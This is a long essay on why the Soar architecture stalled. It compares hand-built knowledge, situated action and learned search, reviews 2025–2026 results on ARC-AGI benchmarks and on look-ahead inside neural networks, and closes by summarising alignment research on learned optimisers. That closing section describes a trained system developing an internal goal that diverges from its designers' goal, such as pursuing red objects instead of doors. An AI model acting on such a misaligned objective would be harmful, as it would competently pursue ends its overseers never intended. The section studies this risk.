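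Lenat tested the idea directly with Cyc, a project he began in 1984 to write down common sense by hand. His team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and recorded what each writer had assumed the reader already knew. Lenat (1995) gave examples such as "You have to be awake to eat" and mentioned a million more like them.

The 1987 paper forecast that fewer than a million *frames*, records that each describe one concept, would bring a significant improvement, and that building them would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. The program would then learn mostly by reading, and after roughly another decade it would have the breadth and depth of human knowledge. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu put the total after 40 years at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and found no evidence of general intelligence. The number of rules can't be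 compared with the number of frames, but the labour was ten times the forecast.

Lenat's position also shifted. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) still defended Cyc but suggested a trustworthy general AI would have to combine explicit reasoning like Cyc's with a language model. They also described a difficulty much like Soar's expensive chunks. Inference is far too slow in a logic that can express everything English can, and Cyc's engineers had to develop special methods to get around this.

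Cyc's record is strong evidence against the idea that people could make a program general by writing down enough facts, but much weaker evidence against the importance of knowledge. Language models have since acquired very broad knowledge by training on text, a route that Lenat and Feigenbaum had dismissed when they listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among their colleagues' vain hopes. They were right about how much a general system has to know, but wrong that people would have to enter the first large part of that knowledge by hand.

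### Where problem spaces come from

A program can know many facts and still be unable to turn a new situation into a problem it can work on. Lenat and Feigenbaum acknowledged this when they wrote that every task requires some minimum of knowledge just to formulate it. Stellan Ohlsson, a psychologist who had trained in Newell and Simon's methods at Carnegie Mellon, considered this the main gap in their theory.

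Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, recalled that Simon and Newell themselves asked in 1971, "How do people generate a problem space when confronted with a new task?" In his view, they never developed a research programme on this question to match their work on search, and looked for general principles elsewhere.

Newell and Simon first looked for a single strategy that would work on every task, and built GPS around means-ends analysis. It failed as a theory of human psychology. In 1974 James Greeno studied people solving a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-person boat, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. People worked forwards in short runs of moves, whereas GPS worked down a stack of subgoals. GPS also relied on a table of operators and differences for each task, and nobody could claim that people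 had learned such a table from experience when the problem was supposed to be new to them.

Newell then turned to the cognitive architecture. Ohlsson considered this research successful but thought it had led psychologists away from problem solving. An architecture's basic steps last from about 50 milliseconds to a few tenths of a second and are the same whether a person is reading, doing sums or facing an unfamiliar problem. To measure them, experimenters chose very short tasks in which people already know what to do. Ohlsson wrote that problem solving becomes invisible at that scale, "like an elephant viewed from one inch away".

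He divided the missing part of the theory into five questions: how people perceive a problem, how they think of relevant actions, where their goal comes from, why they prefer some actions at the outset, and how they judge progress. The river puzzle shows why judging progress is difficult. The natural measure is the number of people on the far bank, but at one point the solver has to bring two of them back, and a person who relies on that measure gets stuck there.

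Soar's designers had settled all five matters for the eight puzzle before the program started. People also formulated the later tasks at which Soar did well, and Laird's conclusion that Soar cannot bootstrap itself into new tasks suggests that it cannot do this formulation itself.

This explanation matches Soar's successes and failures most closely of the five. But Ohlsson was writing about human psychology and did not set out to explain why AI projects stalled. He also identified what was missing but did not supply it, so his essay cannot show that a program with answers to the five questions would be generally intelligent.

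Ohlsson did not blame heuristic search, which he considered a necessary part of anything that solves unfamiliar problems. He argued that someone facing such a problem is bound to make some wrong choices, and after each one can only try something else or give up. He knew of no data against the claim that people search when a problem is unfamiliar, and thought there never would be any.

This argument shows only that a problem solver must vary its behaviour after a failure, which is a weaker claim than Newell's hypothesis. An animal can vary its behaviour without representing states and operators or imagining the results of its actions. An agent that has learned from enough related problems might also solve a new one at the first attempt.

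### Acting without search

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, one of the best-known critics of early AI, argued that skilled people mostly respond directly to a situation, without consulting rules or an inner description of the world. If so, a program that searches through symbols is a poor model of most intelligent behaviour. In the 1980s several AI researchers came to similar conclusions, and some of them built systems to demonstrate them. Their approach became known as *situated action*.

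Philip Agre and David Chapman (1987) wrote Pengi, a program that plays a video game in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks. The penguin can kill the bees by kicking blocks at them. Pengi makes no plans and keeps no model of the maze. It follows rules such as running away when chased, and it identifies objects by their role in the action, such as "the block I'm pushing". Agre and Chapman objected to look-ahead because the number of possibilities explodes in a complex world.

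Rodney Brooks built mobile robots, which he called Creatures, with several layers of control. The lowest layer avoided obstacles detected by sonar, the next made the robot wander, and a third made it explore. Each layer handled only the information required for its task, so no part of the robot had a complete model of its surroundings. Brooks hoped to build up intelligence by adding layers to robots that already worked.

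Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores made an objection closer to Ohlsson's. They wrote that theories of decision making assume a defined set of alternatives, but a manager in a real situation has no such set until an observer describes the situation that way. A programmer has to provide that description before the program runs.

Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, rejected the whole critique. They replied to Winograd and Flores that some symbolic programs revise their own descriptions of a problem. That was true, but such revision was much more limited than the general search for representations that Newell had conceded was unsolved. Vera and Simon's main argument was that Pengi and the Creatures were themselves symbol systems. In Pengi, "the bee that is chasing me" picks out something in the world, which was all they required of a symbol.

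They supported this with two programs for the Tower of Hanoi. One works from a stack of goals without checking where the discs are, so it fails if somebody moves one. The other finds the largest disc that is not yet on the target peg and moves it there if the rules allow. If a disc is in the way, the program tries to move that disc to the remaining peg, and so on until it finds a legal move. After each move, it starts again from the current arrangement. It solves the three-disc puzzle in seven moves, the fewest possible. This second program keeps no plan and can carry on from any arrangement, yet it consists of ordinary production rules.

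Vera and Simon also described practical systems that combined reaction with planning. Navlab, a robot vehicle built at Carnegie Mellon, used a neural network to follow the road. The network could not decide where to turn to reach a destination, so a planner with a map took over at those points. Vera, Bonnie John and Newell had built a Soar model of an expert player of Super Mario Bros. 3. Its labels, such as "closest enemy", work much like Pengi's.

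Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, replied that Vera and Simon had made a category error by confusing symbols inside a system with the symbols people use in everyday life. Vera and Simon defined "symbolic" so broadly that it included even Navlab's neural network, and a definition that covers Pengi, Soar and a neural network cannot explain why one of them is more intelligent than another.

They also defended symbols much better than they defended search. Their second Tower of Hanoi program never compares alternatives, and they accepted that people often act without planning. The critics were largely right on this point, as TacAir-Soar later illustrated.

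This does not explain why Soar failed to become general, because Soar had difficulty with new tasks, where stored responses are least useful. The situated systems did no better with new tasks. Pengi needed rules written in advance for every possible state of its game. Brooks had aimed to build a robot as intelligent as an insect by 1990, but in 1993 Vera and Simon knew of no report that he had succeeded. They added that Navlab's designers had built similar robots, which worked indoors but failed badly outdoors. The most general AI systems built since then have learned mainly from text, with no body and little direct contact with the world, which is hard to reconcile with the stronger versions of the critique.

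### Hand-built structure and computing power

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, blamed the habit of building human understanding into programs. He argued that throughout the history of AI, this improved programs at once, but the improvement later levelled off and simpler methods that used far more computing overtook them. He attributed this pattern to the exponential fall in the cost of computing, which researchers tend to ignore because its effects take somewhat longer to appear than a typical project lasts.

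Sutton's first case was chess. In 1997 a program that relied on massive, deep search defeated the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, where programs also learned to evaluate positions by playing against themselves. Sutton found the pattern again in computer vision and in speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

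Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two kinds of method that seem to go on improving as computing grows. His essay therefore supports Newell's reliance on search but rejects his hand-written rules. In terms of Newell's trade between knowledge and search, Sutton's point is that computers can do more search every year, while writing a rule by hand takes about as much human labour as it ever did.

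Lenat and Feigenbaum had considered this possibility in 1987. They argued that faster computers help only by a constant factor, while the time a search takes grows exponentially with its depth. With 30 options at each step, a machine 900 times faster looks only two steps further ahead. But they made an exception for tasks with a fixed standard of success, where a fast enough machine could succeed. Their examples included beating all humans at chess and understanding speech in real time, so they had already allowed for two of Sutton's four cases.

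In *Artificial intelligence*, Simon (1995) drew a related distinction between human heuristic search and what he called disciplined brute force. He held that human methods were "absolutely essential" for problems with vague goals and no strong mathematical structure. A computer's victory at chess two years later did not refute him, because chess has exact rules and a clear goal.

The game programs also left most of Ohlsson's questions unanswered. People still supplied the board, the legal moves and the definition of winning. Self-play taught the programs to judge positions, which answers one of his five questions. Chess and Go therefore show how far search can go once people have provided the problem space. Speech and vision are better evidence that learning can replace hand-built descriptions of a messy subject, although Sutton noted that vision systems still relied on a few built-in assumptions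 about images.

His short retrospective essay focuses on successes and does not count the general methods that failed to improve with more computing. GPS might be one, though the computers it ran on had very little power by later standards.

Sutton's account needs one refinement when applied to Soar. Computers became thousands of times faster between 1987 and 2022, but Soar did not become correspondingly more general, so a shortage of computing power cannot have been the only problem. Soar had no good way to turn computing power into new knowledge. Chunks only make explicit what its existing rules already imply, and reinforcement learning mostly tunes the choice between operators that a programmer has defined.

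### Death, money and fashion

Some of the causes may have had little to do with the theory. Newell, who was Soar's best-known advocate and the person most likely to have answered psychologists' criticisms of it, died in 1992. But his death cannot have created the main technical gaps, because he and his colleagues had listed them five years earlier. After he died, Laird led the work on Soar for three more decades.

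Military funding may have influenced which gaps received attention. The US Department of Defense supported much AI research at Carnegie Mellon, including Vera and Simon's article, and TacAir-Soar was built for military training. A customer who needs competent simulated pilots by a deadline has more reason to pay for thousands of expert rules than for a program that slowly learns to formulate its own tasks. How far this changed Soar's direction is guesswork.

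Newell and Simon's way of studying people was also hard to pass on. Ohlsson estimated that analysing one person's attempt at one problem took 10 to 30 hours. Newell and Simon's analysis of a 20-minute attempt at DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT fills 95 pages, more than any journal would print, and sensible supervisors steered their doctoral students towards other work. Meanwhile the field was splitting up. In 1995 Simon counted four groups of AI researchers with different goals, and complained that they increasingly went to different conferences and read different journals. These divisions were a disadvantage for a project meant to unify psychology and AI.

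The rise of machine learning then drew people and money away from Soar. This happened partly because of Soar's limits, since researchers tend to move to whatever is producing results. The loss could also have made those limits harder to overcome because, as Sutton observed, time spent on one approach is taken from the other.

Cyc had the same leader for almost forty years and received about $200 million, but it did not become generally intelligent either. The comparison with Soar is rough, because Cyc pursued a different idea in unusual isolation. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside the company as lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed. Soar's software was free and its designers published their methods, so secrecy does not explain its small following. Money and continuity would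 probably have produced more Soar systems, but Cyc gives little reason to think they would have led to general intelligence.

### Which fault mattered most

Systems without Soar's supposed shortcomings offer one way to compare the explanations. Cyc had far more everyday knowledge than any Soar agent, Pengi did without search and planning, and Soar eventually ran on much faster computers. None of these changes produced a general agent, but each was made separately and in a different system, so combining them might have achieved more.

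Nobody found a way for Soar to form its own problem spaces or to learn the concepts and operators needed to build them. Ohlsson's explanation therefore describes the failure best, and Sutton's best explains why decades of work by hand did not fix it. In both explanations, the fault lay mainly in what people had to build for the search, and both could be true even if search was not a mistake.

Only the situated critics blamed search itself for Soar's failure to become general, and their explanation is the weakest. This does not vindicate Newell's hypothesis, however, because Soar's largest working system owed its performance mainly to expert knowledge. Soar's history therefore provides little evidence about how much search a more capable agent would need.

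## Where is search in the AI systems of 2025 and 2026?

Soar's history leaves open how much search a more capable agent would need, but current systems provide some direct evidence. Most of them run on *language models*, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Search can happen in three places in such a system. An outside program can run the search and call the model at each step. The model can write out its own trials and corrections as text. The network can also compare possibilities within the computation that produces a single word or chess move. The first two kinds of search leave a record that people can read, but researchers have to infer the third from experiments.

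### Search programs that call a language model

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu et al., 2023) applied Newell and Simon's account of problem solving to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The paper cited the original report on GPS and called its method "a modern rendition of classical search methods". A language model ordinarily writes one word after another without going back, so one early mistake can ruin an answer. Tree of Thoughts has the model suggest several next steps and rate them, then continues from the best.

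One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, a solution is:

```
13 - 9 = 4     numbers left: 4, 4, 10
10 - 4 = 6     numbers left: 4, 6
4 x 6 = 24
```

A state is the problem plus the equations so far, and an operator adds one equation. GPT-4 proposes equations and then judges whether each new state is sure to reach 24, might reach it, or cannot. An ordinary program runs a breadth-first search, keeping only the five most promising states at each step and prompting GPT-4 to extend them. Yao and colleagues tried it on 100 fairly hard games.

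| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 7.3% |
| Write out the steps, then answer | 4% |
| Write out the steps 100 times and take the most common answer | 9% |
| Write out the steps 100 times and count any correct answer | 49% |
| Tree search, keeping one state at each step | 45% |
| Tree search, keeping five states at each step | 74% |

The fourth method did worse than the full tree search, even with the unfair advantage of having somebody else pick out the correct answer. About 60% of the attempts that wrote out the steps had already failed at the first equation, so there was a lot to gain from judging states early.

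In small crosswords, GPT-4 got 60% of the words right with depth-first search and about 16% when it wrote out its steps without search. When Yao and colleagues removed backtracking from the search, the score fell from 60% to 20%.

The gains depended on the model and the task. With the weaker GPT-3.5, tree search solved only 19% of the Game of 24 puzzles. On school arithmetic problems that GPT-4 already did well, a simple version of the method raised its score from 86% to 90%. Search therefore helped most when the model could propose and judge steps fairly well but seldom got a whole solution right on the first try.

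Yao and colleagues still set up the problem spaces themselves. They decided what counted as a step in each task, wrote the instructions for proposing and judging steps, and chose the search method. Their system improved on Soar because nobody had to write rules for generating equations or recognising hopeless positions. GPT-4 could do both from its general knowledge.

By 2026, language models could do more of the formulation themselves. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has up to seven actions, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed on their first try, and 100% means the system was at least as efficient as people on every level.

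In *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes each game's rules as a program that describes the objects on the screen and predicts what each action will do to them. Schema replays every move made so far and reports any wrong predictions so that the model can correct the program. The model then chooses a target and a search method. Schema searches inside the program, which uses no moves in the real game, and carries out the resulting plan one action at a time. If a prediction fails, Schema stops and returns control to the model.

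Schema's model has to work out from experiments the kind of knowledge that people wrote into Soar's seven rules for the eight puzzle. This comes much closer to a machine forming its own problem spaces than anything in Soar's history. The task is still easier than forming problem spaces in general, because every game comes as a grid with a short list of legal actions.

On the 25 public games, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in its usual programming setup, where it could already take notes and run code, and 99.2% with Schema. Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of Schema one at a time to see which mattered, using a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten games that took people the most actions.

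| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No checking of the rules against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search tools | 59.2% |
| Rules written as prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No checking of predictions while a plan is running | 52.4% |

Removing the search tools lowered the score by about 14 points, so search helped. Removing the checks on a running plan lowered it by even more. In one game without these checks, the agent wrongly assumed that it could reuse refuelling stations, and it continued for 42 moves after its first failed prediction until it ran out of energy. Ten games are too few to rank the parts reliably, but the results show that an agent that forms its own problem space also needs a way to detect when that space is wrong. Soar's designers could largely avoid this difficulty in the eight puzzle because they knew the rules.

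### Trial and error written out as text

Many language models now write out long reasoning before they answer. This reasoning often contains a search, in which the model tries an approach, detects that it has failed and returns to an earlier point. No outside program keeps a list of the remaining alternatives.

This habit affects how well a model learns. In 2025, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models on Countdown, a game much like the Game of 24. The model that already tended to check its results and backtrack improved far more. The other model caught up when the researchers trained it on examples of checking and backtracking before reinforcement learning, even when the answers in those examples were wrong.

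Also in 2025, however, Jiahao Lu and colleagues argued that reasoning models wander through the possibilities in their written search instead of exploring them systematically. They found invalid steps, repeated visits to possibilities already explored, and conclusions that did not follow from the reasoning. A wandering search can succeed on a small problem but becomes much less reliable as the problem grows.

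Models have improved greatly since then, but Zeng and colleagues observed similar behaviour in 2026. One ARC-AGI-3 level requires the player to fit pieces together by their connectors. An agent that recorded the rules in prose kept reconsidering how the connectors worked and took 1,219 actions. With the rules in a program, the agent could list the possible arrangements and took 279 actions. On a level of another game, an agent without search tools had a program that correctly predicted all 252 earlier moves, but it still worked out its route by hand. It took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete system. Zeng and colleagues chose these levels as illustrations, so the differences are larger than the average benefit.

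More reasoning can partly make up for the missing structure. Zeng and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, on 21 text games with hidden rules. At medium reasoning effort, it won 11 games in the basic setup and 19 with Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 in the basic setup and all 21 with Schema.

Long written searches also depend on memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning, and condensing it when it grew too long, tripled the model's score without any change to the model.

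ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, made a similar comparison on non-public games. In the standard setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and it scored 62.7%. A setup that preserved its reasoning between moves raised the score to 99.9%. It also lowered the cost from $26,000 to about $19,000, because the model could reuse earlier work.

In the standard setup, raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased Astra's score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It also cut the cost from about $48,000 to $26,000, because Astra needed fewer actions. Thinking longer before each move replaced trial and error in the game, much as look-ahead does in Soar.

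ARC Prize noticed that Astra wrote down the rules of a game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking states and planning actions. This looks a lot like a problem space, although nobody had told the model to use one. But the more successful setup kept the reasoning in a form that outsiders cannot read, so they can't tell from the scores how many alternatives Astra compared, or how often it chose the right move without comparing any.

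### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Even complete and readable reasoning might leave out some of the computation behind an answer, so researchers also look for search inside networks. The most thorough work concerns Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the tree search. The network chooses a move in a single pass over the position and still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It learned from moves chosen by tree search, so it could have learned many patterns, or learned to look ahead by itself.

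In one puzzle, White moves a knight to the square g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should have some information about h4 while choosing the knight move. Leela's network is convenient for testing this because it keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 or so that the network solved and a weaker version did not. This removed many positions in which simple pattern recognition would be enough. They then ran three kinds of experiment:

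1. **Replacing the numbers for one square.** They changed a detail of the board so that a different move was best, and copied one square's numbers from that run into the original run. When they did this in a middle layer for the square where the player's next move would land (h4 in the example), the correct first move typically became much less likely. The average effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares had less than a third of the effect, measured in log odds.
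2. **Cutting a connection.** One part of the network passes information from the later square back to the square of the first move. Setting a single number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. It reduced the chance of the correct move by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 18%.
3. **Reading out the future move.** A simple classifier used the network's internal numbers to predict where the player's next move would land, and was right 92% of the time. With an untrained network, the figure was 15%.

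The classifier shows only that the information is present. The other two experiments are stronger evidence because they show that the network uses the information to choose its move.

This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but search also requires comparing several lines of play, and Jenner and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether the network does this. They had also selected difficult tactical positions, so their results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. Nor could they describe the whole procedure it uses.

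*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used 609 puzzles to test the same network for alternative lines of play. When Cruz disturbed the squares that mattered to one line, the network often switched to the other. This suggests that it had information about both lines, which brings it closer to search. He also found traces of later moves, up to the seventh counting both players, though the last were faint.

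The effects varied greatly with the type of puzzle. For example, one component mattered a lot when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, but much less in other puzzles. Soar uses the same look-ahead procedure for any set of tied operators. The network seems to have something more like a collection of specialised mechanisms, although some of them work over several distances.

The network also does not always play the right move when it finds it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have chosen had it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move and the final output did not. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate, and in 97% of them the network's estimate of the winning chances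 favoured the right move over the one it chose.

Sandmann and colleagues blamed a learned preference for safe play, which grows stronger in the late layers. About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played quiet moves instead. When the researchers weakened the preference, the network chose the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles. A bolder network might not play better in general, because bold moves were correct in nearly all of these positions. Still, the experiment shows that researchers can find a working look-ahead mechanism in a network and still predict its behaviour wrongly.

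### Planning in Sokoban and in verse

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level impossible. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues examined a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without being given a search program or a description of the rules. They could tell from the network's internal numbers which way it would later push the boxes, and changing those numbers changed what it did.

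The plans also improved when the network had extra processing steps before its first move. They seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until the parts met. This is stronger evidence of a search-like process than the chess results, because the researchers could watch a plan develop. But the network was small, it played only one game, and its internal layout matched the grid of the puzzle. A language model has no such layout, and for many of its tasks nobody knows what an internal plan would look like.

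The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from rhyming. In 2025, Anthropic researchers described how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, the model had internal representations of "rabbit" and "habit". It normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that representation, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

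The model had therefore chosen the last word in advance and wrote the line to reach it. It also had more than one candidate word, as a search would require, but two words can be active at once simply because both rhyme. The experiment did not show that the model composed a possible line for each word and compared the results, as Soar would in look-ahead. A multi-step plan for a practical task would also be much harder to find than a single word at the end of a line.

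### Joining Soar to language models

Language models have some of what Soar lacked, including general knowledge and the ability to interpret an unfamiliar description. In 2024, Robert Wray, James Kirk and John Laird used language models to turn a plain description of a type of problem into a definition of its problem space, which a separate system could then search with general methods. Soar's designers had always done this part of the work themselves, though the three researchers called their result preliminary. In a 2025 paper, they listed design patterns that had recurred in older architectures, looked for them in language-model agents, and used the missing ones to suggest what to build next.

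In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had language models write Soar's rules. They tested this on the water jug problem, in which the player must, for instance, measure out one litre using a five-litre jug and a three-litre jug. A language model writes a set of rules from the problem description, and Soar runs them. A second component, also based on a language model, uses the record of the run to suggest corrections, and the cycle repeats. The system stores the best rules in a library so that it can reuse them later.

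The method produced working rules more than 86% of the time. It also found rules that guided the search well. With them, Soar took on average 1.98 times as many decision cycles as the best possible solution, and about a thousandth as many as with the baseline rules.

However, the library already contained material from Soar's official tutorials, including rules for the water jug problem itself, which was the only puzzle tested. The experiment is good evidence that language models can take over the tedious job of writing Soar code, but weak evidence that they can formulate a task for which no such examples exist.

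Language-model agents also resemble the older architectures when nobody has deliberately combined the two. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares ten older designs, including Soar and ACT-R, with eight general frameworks for language-model agents and 42 more specialised systems. It judges similarity by what information each mechanism uses, what triggers it, what it changes, and whether the outcome affects later behaviour, rather than by shared labels such as "memory" or "planning".

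They found that the newer agents had many of the older mechanisms, but developers had often arrived at them independently. Similarity alone is therefore poor evidence that Soar influenced a later system. Tree of Thoughts, which explicitly credits Newell and Simon, may be less typical than it looks.

Fan and Lan could not find some combinations, including Soar's own sequence of impasse, subgoal and chunk. Some newer agents recover from failures and some store new skills, but none in the review linked all these steps. Fan and Lan did not claim that adding the combination would improve an agent, and no second researcher had independently checked their classifications. Their search ended on 26 July 2026, so an agent with this combination may already exist.

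### Unfamiliar puzzles with and without neural networks

ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles from the same series as the games described above, allows a rough comparison between old and new methods. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so a programmer can't write the answers in advance.

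In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how far a program could get in 2026 without a neural network. Their system, AlexNot, uses evolutionary search, guided by hand-built pattern detectors, to look for a short program that reproduces the examples. It solved 16 of the 120 tasks in the public evaluation set (13.33%). Each task took about 30 seconds on one processor and cost $0.000035.

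GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. The two scores come from different tests. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. Anyone can see the public set. ARC Prize uses a semi-private set for its leaderboard and for the running scores in its contest, and some outside companies may have seen those tasks while testing their models. Final contest scores come from a private set that no outsider has seen.

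A fairer comparison uses the public set for both methods. Imbue (2026), an AI company, reported 95% on it with an evolutionary method built around Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A language model's training data may include public tasks, which would inflate its score. But *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of that year's contest, a system called Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private set. Familiarity with the tasks therefore can't explain most of the gap.

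| System | Method | Score | Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Symbolic program search | 13.33% | Public |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with evolutionary search | Language model and search | 95% | Public |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Symbolic search and neural network | 31.53% | Contest leaderboard |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Language model | 95.8% | ARC Prize leaderboard |
| NVARC, 2025 winner | Neural network | 24.03% | Private |
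| Fields Model, 2026 winner | Contest system, run offline | 91.25% | Private |

Case and Danger compared AlexNot's 13.33% with the three best private scores of 2025, which ARC Prize lists as 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%. By that standard, it was respectable for a program that cost so little to run, but a year later it was far behind. Combining AlexNot with NVARC, the 2025 winner, gave 31.53%, which suggests that the symbolic program solved some tasks that the neural network missed, though this comparison is also across different sets.

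Systems on both sides of the gap use search. Imbue's search method multiplied the score of the language model Kimi K2.5 by 2.8 and that of Gemini 3 Flash by 1.8. The system in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reached 87.22% on the contest leaderboard with a freely available language model. Several copies of the model independently wrote and tested programs, and another stage inspected and revised their answers. Like AlexNot's search, this is a form of generate and test, but with a far better source of candidates. Frieder attributed the result to many complementary choices in design and training rather than to any single component.

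The comparison between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6.2 Astra also fits Newell's trade-off between knowledge and search. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95% with Imbue's method, which adds a search outside the model, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well without it. The newer model doesn't necessarily search less, since it may do more of the searching in its own reasoning.

On ARC-AGI-3, progress was even faster. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, give the best verified score on the semi-private games as 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. Faisal reported these scores in December:

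| Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup, which is the fairer way to compare models from different companies. The best entry in the ARC-AGI-3 contest had to run offline and scored 72.56%. Case and Danger have published only design sketches for a version of AlexNot that could play these games, so their purely symbolic approach has no ARC-AGI-3 score yet.

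## Does this history count against picturing advanced AI as a searcher?

Many people who study the risks of AI picture a highly capable system as a searcher. In this *search-centred image*, the system generates many possible plans, predicts the outcome of each, and picks the one that best meets its goal. The image is older than language models and draws partly on early thought experiments about machines that pursue one goal without limit. Newell and Simon also equated problem solving with search, so Soar's failure to become general might seem to count against the image.

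### Why a trained system might learn to search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) made the picture of advanced AI as a searcher precise. It defines an *optimiser* as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The definition depends on how a system works, not what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

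Training a neural network is itself a search through possible settings of the network. The resulting network is usually not a searcher, but Hubinger and colleagues argue that it could be, and that its objective might then differ from the one its designers trained it on. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to look for red things. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, it would competently find its way to the red objects instead of the doors.

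They give two main reasons why training might produce a searcher. One is variety. Training can either tune the network's response to each kind of situation or teach the network to work out responses for itself. Let N be the number of kinds of situation, P the total effort available in training, and f(x) the effort it takes to produce a network that can do x units of optimising on its own. If the remaining effort is spread evenly, each situation benefits from

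(P − f(x)) / N + x

units in all. To take an invented example, suppose each unit of x costs 100 units of training. With ten kinds of situation, paying that price takes 10 units of tuning away from each and gives back 1, so tuning is better. With a thousand kinds, it takes away only 0.1 and still gives back 1, so search is better.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. One is that every situation needs a completely separate policy. Soar's chunks show that this can be badly wrong, since 61 rules were enough to solve the eight puzzle from any solvable starting position. When situations have so much in common, tuning for one also helps with the others, which weakens the pressure towards search.

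The other reason is that a short program for solving any maze takes up less space than a list of every turn in a long maze. If training favours simple solutions, it might produce the program even when the network has seen only one maze.

The paper also gives reasons to expect less search. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe. If training penalises slow answers, it favours heuristics worked out in advance over searching when deciding. This is Newell's trade-off between knowledge and search, except that training plays the role that chunking plays in Soar.

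John Wentworth (as johnswentworth, 2022) extended the case in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. He thinks many sceptics picture a crude kind of search that generates complete plans and throws out the bad ones. People don't plan a grocery trip that way. Someone with a full calendar first looks for a free hour, because time is her tightest constraint. Then she picks a shop near where she will be. When she remembers the frozen food, she moves the trip to the end of the day so she can go straight home.

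One way to solve a hard problem is to first solve an easier version that leaves out most of the constraints, then use that solution as a guide to the full problem. This technique is called *relaxation*. In a maze, for instance, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which suggests where to explore first. Relaxation works on many kinds of problem, so a search process that uses it can make its own heuristics. Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that accepts any goal from a broad range and returns a plan. He expects training on varied tasks to favour such a process, partly because it can also be applied to its own subproblems.

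johnswentworth's account of search comes close to describing Soar, although he illustrates it with path-finding algorithms. Soar searched its subgoals with the same decision procedure as its main task. R1-Soar planned in simplified problem spaces that ignored some constraints. Chunking stored the solutions for reuse, which johnswentworth also lists as a useful trick.

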